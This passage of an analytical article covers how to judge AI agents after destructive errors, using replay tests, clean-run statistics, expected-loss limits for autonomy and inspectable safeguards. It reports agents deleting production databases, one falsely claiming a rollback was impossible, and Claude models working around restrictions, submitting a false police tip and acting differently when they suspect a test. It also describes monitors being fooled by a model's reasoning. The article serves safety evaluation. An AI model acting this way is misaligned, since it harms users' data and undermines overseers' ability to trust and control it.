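| A note stating the relevant fact | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 62% for the others |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

A promise to follow the rules is most like the restated rule, which did not prevent most of the harm. An accurate diagnosis is more like the note about the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit rebuild, the note was a warning that running the tests would drop the production database. So if an apology improves an agent's behaviour, the useful part is probably the information about the hazard.

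These notes appeared after every tool result, much closer to the harmful action than a saved rule would usually be, but timing may not matter much. When the researchers replayed individual harmful steps, a warning at least halved the harm in 53 of the 208 runs whether it appeared in the first or the last tool result. In 19 others only the early warning did so, and in 6 only the late one.

A replay can also test the agent's account of its error. If the agent blames a particular step, the developer can replace that step with the action the agent says it should have taken, then let the run continue. Canale and Soulis used this method to test 13 frontier models' diagnoses of 62 failed runs by other agents. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with replaying the original action. But GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at diagnosing failures afterwards,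 was the worst of five models at preventing them when it watched runs as they happened. So a good explanation isn't enough to show that a model would have avoided the error.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent makes an error with probability r in each run, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

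upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Runs without an error | 95% upper bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 74 | 4% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Suppose an agent makes an error in 40 of 100 replays. The developer then fixes something, and the agent makes no errors in the next 100. The recurrence rate was probably between 31% and 50% before the fix and is at most about 3% after it. If the rate were still 40%, the chance of 100 runs without an error would be less than one in a billion billion. The developer can be confident that the fix worked in this situation, though the error could still occur.

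Rare errors are much harder to test. If the agent had erred in only 2 of the first 100 replays, no errors in the next 100 would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because an agent with an unchanged error rate of 2% would complete 100 replays without an error 13% of the time.

How a fix works is sometimes better evidence than the number of failures in testing. In one attack that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, a tool changes after the user has approved it. The attack caused harm in 15 of 16 runs when the software recognised approved tools by name, and in none of 16 when it checked a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. The formula gives an upper bound of 17% for the rate of harm with the fingerprint check, but there is good reason to expect a much lower rate because the software blocks the altered tool whatever the agent decides.

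Running more replays is usually affordable. Wang and colleagues could test a new model on their whole collection of incidents for $0.54 to $47, depending on the model.

#### Why one success is weak evidence

After an apology, users often give the agent the same task again and feel reassured when it doesn't repeat the error. Suppose a fix has either worked, leaving a recurrence rate of 1%, or failed, leaving a rate of 40%. A clean run is 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, times as likely if the fix worked, so it is only slightly stronger evidence than the hypothetical promise with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the ratios for independent runs multiply, so ten clean runs give a ratio of about 150, and eight are enough to lower the probability that the fix failed from 30% to below 1%. Ten promises from the same agent would add little to the first, because they are not independent.

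Researchers use two measures to distinguish occasional from consistent success. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that must not delete a database. An agent that avoids this error 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row.

The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be large in current agents. Kansal and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B three times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It solved 57 tasks at least once, for a pass@3 of 64.0%, but it also failed 26 of those at least once, so its pass^3 was only 34.8%. About a third of its successful runs were on tasks that it failed in another run, so a user who saw one success could easily have overestimated its reliability.

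### When a clean result can mislead

#### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the software always chooses the most likely next piece of text, 100 replays from the same point may all be identical and so count as only one run. The developer should use the sampling settings of the real system and, if those leave no randomness, vary the situation between runs.

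The same problem arises when a developer combines results from several situations. Suppose an agent completes 30 clean runs in each of ten situations. If it behaves the same way every time in a given situation, those 300 runs provide only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of situations in which it errs is then 26%, not 1%. Since Wang and colleagues found that most of the variation was between incidents, a developer would usually learn more from ten runs in each of 30 situations than from 30 runs in each of ten.

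#### Copies that differ from the real system

A reconstruction of an incident can omit whatever caused the error. Wang and colleagues had a different model rebuild 11 of their incidents from the written records, without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but the two versions matched on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. Public reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the tool results that led up to the harmful step, so a developer with the full log can make a much closer reconstruction than an outsider.

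The software around the model may matter as well. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of their rebuilt incidents in Codex CLI and Claude Code, two commercial coding products, the models caused harm about as often as in the researchers' own test software. In the Replit rebuild, the agents in both products asked for permission instead of breaking the code freeze. That is a good sign, but with only three runs for each product, the result is compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 63%.

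If the agent doesn't repeat the error, the developer should check that the error is possible in the copy before relying on the result. Wang and colleagues did this by telling a cheap model to follow every instruction it read. If even that model causes no harm, the copy may be missing the hazard. The check flagged 44 of the 51 rebuilt incidents that the five main models did not repeat. They later reproduced 39 of the 51 by using older or weaker models or by changing the copy.

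#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test. Upstox reported that Anthropic had found a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. The model generally complied more with safety expectations in such situations. A replay test could therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

Tests can also overstate how likely an agent is to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation. They might have been more careful with a real target, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

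An agent should be less likely to suspect a test in a replayed real session than in an invented scenario, because everything in the context up to the starting point comes from ordinary work. The developer can also search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test and compare error rates between runs with and without them, although a model doesn't always write down what it suspects. If the agent errs in 40 of 100 runs with nothing added, suspicion isn't preventing the error. But suspicion could still explain a lower error rate in another set of runs if the change made there, such as an oddly worded rule, made the test more obvious.

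A widely reported incident might also be in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each of their 108 rebuilt incidents, and the models named the right incident for only 12. Those 12 led to harm about as often as the others, so recognizing the incident probably had little effect on the results.

#### Near variants of the situation

An agent may learn not to delete one folder and still make the same mistake with another. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a test for this using "sibling" tasks, which change the details but keep the conditions for the error. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet and forgot to save the result, a sibling task might have it query a database and save the result. The error counts as a general habit if it recurs in a large enough share of the siblings, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none.

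A sibling counts once if the error appears in any of its runs, so the share of siblings counted rises with the number of runs. If each run has a 10% chance of repeating the error, it would appear in 10% of siblings after one run each and in 41% after five. A developer comparing an agent before and after a fix should therefore use the same number of runs per sibling both times.

Inventing new scenarios from a description is less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write look-alike scenarios, but behaviour in these correlated only weakly with behaviour in the original evaluations (+0.14 on average, as noted earlier). Rates of the behaviour were also 11 percentage points lower on average than in the originals.

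The exception was the evaluation involving blackmail and other serious harm, where the correlation was +0.56. It fell to +0.27 when the writer of the scenarios could see the original prompts. Blandfort and Pawar explain that the writer then copied the format, such as an inbox full of emails, without recreating the pressure that led models to misbehave. When it had only a general description, it focused its scenarios on the decision that mattered.

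A replica of PocketOS could have the right file names and cloud provider but lack the credential mismatch that gave the agent a reason to delete something. It is safer to start from the recorded session and change one detail at a time, such as the name of the volume or where the token is stored. The developer should run each variant without the fix before testing the fix on it. If the agent never errs in a variant without the fix, clean runs with the fix are no evidence that it works there.

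## How much evidence justifies consequential actions

A recurrence rate of 3% might be fine for an agent that renames photos and far too high for one that manages a live database. A user who lets an agent act unsupervised gains a little each time, usually the time they would have spent checking its work, and occasionally pays for an error. Unsupervised action is worthwhile only if

chance of error × cost of an error < benefit per use

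Suppose an agent deletes old storage volumes, and letting it work alone saves a developer $50 of checking per use. If it deletes the wrong volume, the company loses $200,000. Letting it work alone saves more than it loses on average only if the error rate is below 50/200,000, or 1 in 4,000. By the formula for error-free runs, the developer would need about 12,000 of them, all independent, to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

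Now suppose the company has a tested backup, so a wrong deletion costs only $500 of an engineer's time. The acceptable error rate rises to 1 in 10, and about 30 clean runs are enough. The company needs only 1/400 as much evidence as before, even though the agent is no more careful.

This works only if the backup survives the agent's error. PocketOS kept backups on the volume that its agent deleted, so they didn't protect against that deletion. If a backup sometimes fails, the expected cost of an error is the average of $200,000 and $500, weighted by the chance of each outcome.

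| Chance that the backup fails | Expected cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no backup) | $200,000 | 1 in 4,000 | about 12,000 |
| 10% | $20,450 | 1 in 409 | about 1,200 |
| 1% | $2,495 | 1 in 50 | about 150 |
| 0% | $500 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |

Testing the backup is therefore usually a better use of a developer's time than watching the agent for another thousand runs. The $500 figure also depends on a quick restoration, and PocketOS went a whole weekend without its data.

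The figure of 12,000 is deliberately strict. If all error rates are assumed equally likely before any runs, the chance of an error on the next run after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), so about 4,000 clean runs would bring the expected loss down to $50. But that assumption is hard to justify, and real runs are rarely independent, so 12,000 is safer.

The rule also needs adjusting in some cases. A company that could not survive a $200,000 loss should count it as more than $200,000. And if a human reviewer would catch only half of the agent's errors, removing the reviewer adds half as much expected loss as removing one who would catch them all, so the acceptable error rate doubles to 1 in 2,000.

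A promise would rarely change the decision. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier, it would lower an estimated risk of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,500, just enough to permit the action. This would happen only if the estimate before the promise was between 1 in 4,000 and about 1 in 2,700, and a developer would need thousands of runs to know whether the risk was in that range.

### Error rates in real use

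In the 20,574 coding sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed, agents caused 1,361 episodes of damage that was easy to reverse (about one per 15 sessions) and 11 of damage that was hard to reverse (about one per 1,900). In the hard-to-reverse cases, agents did things like finalise a release without confirmation, or rewrite a project's version history and delete uncommitted work. If each session counts as one use, the rate of easily reversed damage is within the 1-in-10 limit, but the rate of hard-to-reverse damage is about twice the 1-in-4,000 limit.

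These rates probably make unsupervised agents look safer than they are. Developers were present in these sessions and often stepped in, and the researchers warn that the low rate of damage depends on this continuous review. The count also covers only errors that developers objected to. The language model that rated severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, and if just 1% of the "easily reversed" episodes were actually hard to reverse, the number of serious cases would more than double. Five of the 11 serious cases damaged something outside the project, so a backup of the project would not have helped in all of them.

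An error rate can vary greatly depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic initially reported three incidents of unauthorised access in a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000. BTW Media warned against treating this as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

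The second rate is about 10,000 times the first. The AISI figure is the better model for estimating how often Claude will delete a customer's database, because all 43 runs gave the agent a real opportunity to do harm, but neither rate is itself such an estimate.

A user applying the expected-loss rule also needs the rate per task, or per use of the dangerous permission, rather than per completion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, an agent that produced 200 completions per task would try to get around a restriction in about 2% of tasks.

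### What makes a record count

A record of error-free runs supports a decision only if the runs used the same model, tools and permissions on the same kind of task. Someone must also have checked the outcomes in the logs, because an error may draw no complaints. In July 2026, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them eleven weeks later, in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Until then, anyone relying on complaints would have counted the run as error-free.

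The check should examine what the agent did, without relying on its explanation. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the incidents it had disclosed. They would have missed Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. A program that just checked for uploads to outside servers would not have had this weakness.

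A check can also miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

A record must include hard cases, in which the agent had both a reason and an opportunity to make the error. If 1,000 runs were clean but only 20 of them contained the hazard, the upper bound on the error rate should be calculated from those 20, which makes it 14% rather than 0.3%. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The incidents happened in exercises with such mixed signals.

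According to the AI Incident Database, Railway's Cooper responded to the PocketOS deletion by saying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this". But the agent had used an older route into Railway's systems, which bypassed the delay that applied when customers deleted a volume from the dashboard. Passing tests on the dashboard would not have shown whether that route was safe.

#### What voids a record

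An agent needs a new track record whenever its underlying model changes. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, two newer models did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5, so the Mythos 5 record would have greatly overstated their risk. An old record can also understate a new model's risk, and if the switch between models is automatic, the user may not notice that the record no longer applies. A developer can build a new record faster by keeping a set of replay tests that includes every past error and running it on each new model before switching. Railway similarly tests its own agent continuously on real-world cases, according to Abdelwahab.

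An agent's record is also no evidence of how it will use new permissions. Ten thousand clean runs by an agent that cannot delete volumes don't show what it will do once it can. At PocketOS, the agent gained this ability without anyone deciding to grant it, when it found a token with broader permissions than its owner realised.

An unfamiliar task has the same effect, even if the model and permissions stay the same. The agent completed ten repair tasks without error before the September 2026 deletion, but they did not resemble the eleventh, so it effectively had no record on that kind of task. Even ten similar tasks would have shown only that its error rate was probably below 26%.

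A change of computer can make an agent's past record a poor guide to what it will do next. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and years of course data while using Claude Code. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. Even a long record from a correctly configured laptop would not have covered that situation.

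### Earned autonomy

Some people would widen an agent's permissions as its record grows, while others would never rely on a record, however long, to justify an irreversible action.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes advice close to each position. CJ Combs, an AI consultant, recommends treating agents like interns, which suggests giving them more responsibility over time. But Combs also says anyone who gives an agent destructive commands needs a way to recover the data. Avinash Rajeev of PwC would let agents coordinate work and track progress but leave critical steps, such as updating a database or deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script. The script uses specified credentials, records what it changed, and can save an "undo file" with the information needed to restore the original state.

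Under the step-by-step approach, an agent might first propose actions for a person to approve, then take actions that cost little to undo, and later take ones that cost more to undo. The table shows how long each step would take if the agent ran 20 times per working day, made no errors and saved $50 per run.

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
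| $500 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 2 days |
| $5,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 months |
| $200,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | over 2 years |

The first two steps are practical for many companies, and refusing to take them has risks. People who must approve hundreds of routine requests will probably stop reading them carefully, so their approvals will no longer protect anyone. The approval stage also produces useful evidence if the developer counts every rejected proposal as an error, since the agent would have carried it out at the next stage.

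The last step is much harder to defend. An agent is unlikely to run on the same model for two years. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship in April 2026, and developers were using Claude Opus 5 by August. A large provider could collect 12,000 runs in a day by pooling its customers' records, but most of those runs might be easy or involve systems very different from the one at risk. Replay tests are also faster, but when the rate is as low as 1 in 4,000, even small differences between the copy and the real system could distort the result.

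A good record can also lead people to remove the protections that keep errors from doing serious harm. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it both make and execute the changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He got his data back with help from Amazon Web Services, his cloud provider.

Supporters of earned autonomy would need to show that a clean record under supervision predicts a low error rate without it. Researchers could take agents with records of different lengths, remove the approval step in copies of their systems, and compare how often they err on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If agents with long records did no better on the unfamiliar tasks than those with short ones, a record would justify autonomy only for the work it covered.

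Supporters of a permanent ban would need to show that the restrictions stop harmful actions without unacceptable drawbacks. For the restrictions to work, people must be able to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, which is difficult when even a token's owner doesn't know what the token can do. The people who approve actions must reject the bad ones, and the agent must not be able to get the same result another way. The last condition is a real concern because agents often work around restrictions.

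On current evidence, earned autonomy makes sense for actions that are easy to undo, and a ban makes sense for those that could cause very large, permanent losses. A company can often move an action from the second group to the first, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. But a bank that refuses transfers above a daily limit of $500 can limit the loss, much as a backup does, even though the transferred money is gone.

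### Changes that someone can inspect

After an error, a change to an agent's permissions or to the systems around it is better evidence than a promise, because someone other than the agent can test it. The tests below use data that nobody needs.

| Change | How to test it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Try a forbidden deletion with the new token and check that the service refuses | The agent finds another token |
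| Required confirmation | Send a deletion request without approval and check that nothing happens | Someone approves without reading |
| Delayed deletion | Delete a volume, then undo it | Nobody notices before the deadline |
| Restored backup | Restore it to a separate machine and compare the records | Recent data is missing |

Each test takes minutes and gives nearly the same result every time, because ordinary software enforces the change. The last column shows why a company should make more than one of these changes. For example, a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

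Railway's changes after the PocketOS deletion include a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes through its API and, as Abdelwahab explains, a delay on deleting their backups. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway's API tokens effectively gave full access and couldn't be limited to certain operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones restricted to a single project or environment, but that the interface didn't make the right choice obvious.

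Both descriptions can be accurate. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the deletion of a production volume, but it would still have allowed volumes in staging to be deleted. Railway said it would review how it presents the choice. Until it changes the interface, that is also a promise, and customers can check their own tokens in the meantime.

Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS and Railway were working together to improve Railway's tools. Those improvements would protect PocketOS from another deletion of the same kind, but PocketOS would still need to remove powerful tokens from its files and keep a recent backup somewhere else.

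Replit's changes differ in how much they depend on the agent. Separating development databases from live ones protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions, and customers can test the separation. Replit also addressed the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that the agent now searches the company's documentation so that it can give more accurate information. That should help, but users still have to rely on the agent to search, find the right page and report it correctly. The checkpoints that restored Lemkin's data are better protection because they work regardless of what the agent says.

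### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own models in 2026. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it paused its cybersecurity tests and restarted them only once new safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

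The company also asked outside testers to keep test environments offline by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, testers should have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for forbidden routes when no permitted one works. AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

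Anthropic found more incidents in a review it began in July. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

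Most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Instructions can also leave gaps. In the test that produced the false murder tip, Claude was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) noted that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A longer list might have closed that gap, but the next task would probably have revealed another.

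Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. However, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic said alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Because restoring access depends on the monitoring, no assurance from Claude could meet Anthropic's condition.

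The monitoring also has to be fast enough to prevent the harm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. This could interrupt an attack like those in Anthropic's tests, where runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. It would be too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, which a monitor can prevent only by blocking the command before it runs.

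A monitor that blocks actions in time can greatly reduce the number of clean runs an agent needs, because harm then requires both an error by the agent and a miss by the monitor:

chance of harm = chance of an error × chance that the monitor misses it

Suppose the agent errs in fewer than 1 in 100 runs and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 40 of those errors. The chance of harm is then below 1 in 4,000, the limit in the $200,000 example. About 300 runs without an error would support the first figure, and 120 test errors, all caught, would support the second. This takes 420 tests instead of 12,000, although the combined result is somewhat less certain because both bounds have to hold. The test errors must also resemble the ones the agent really makes, including those that come with a persuasive explanation of why the action is harmless.
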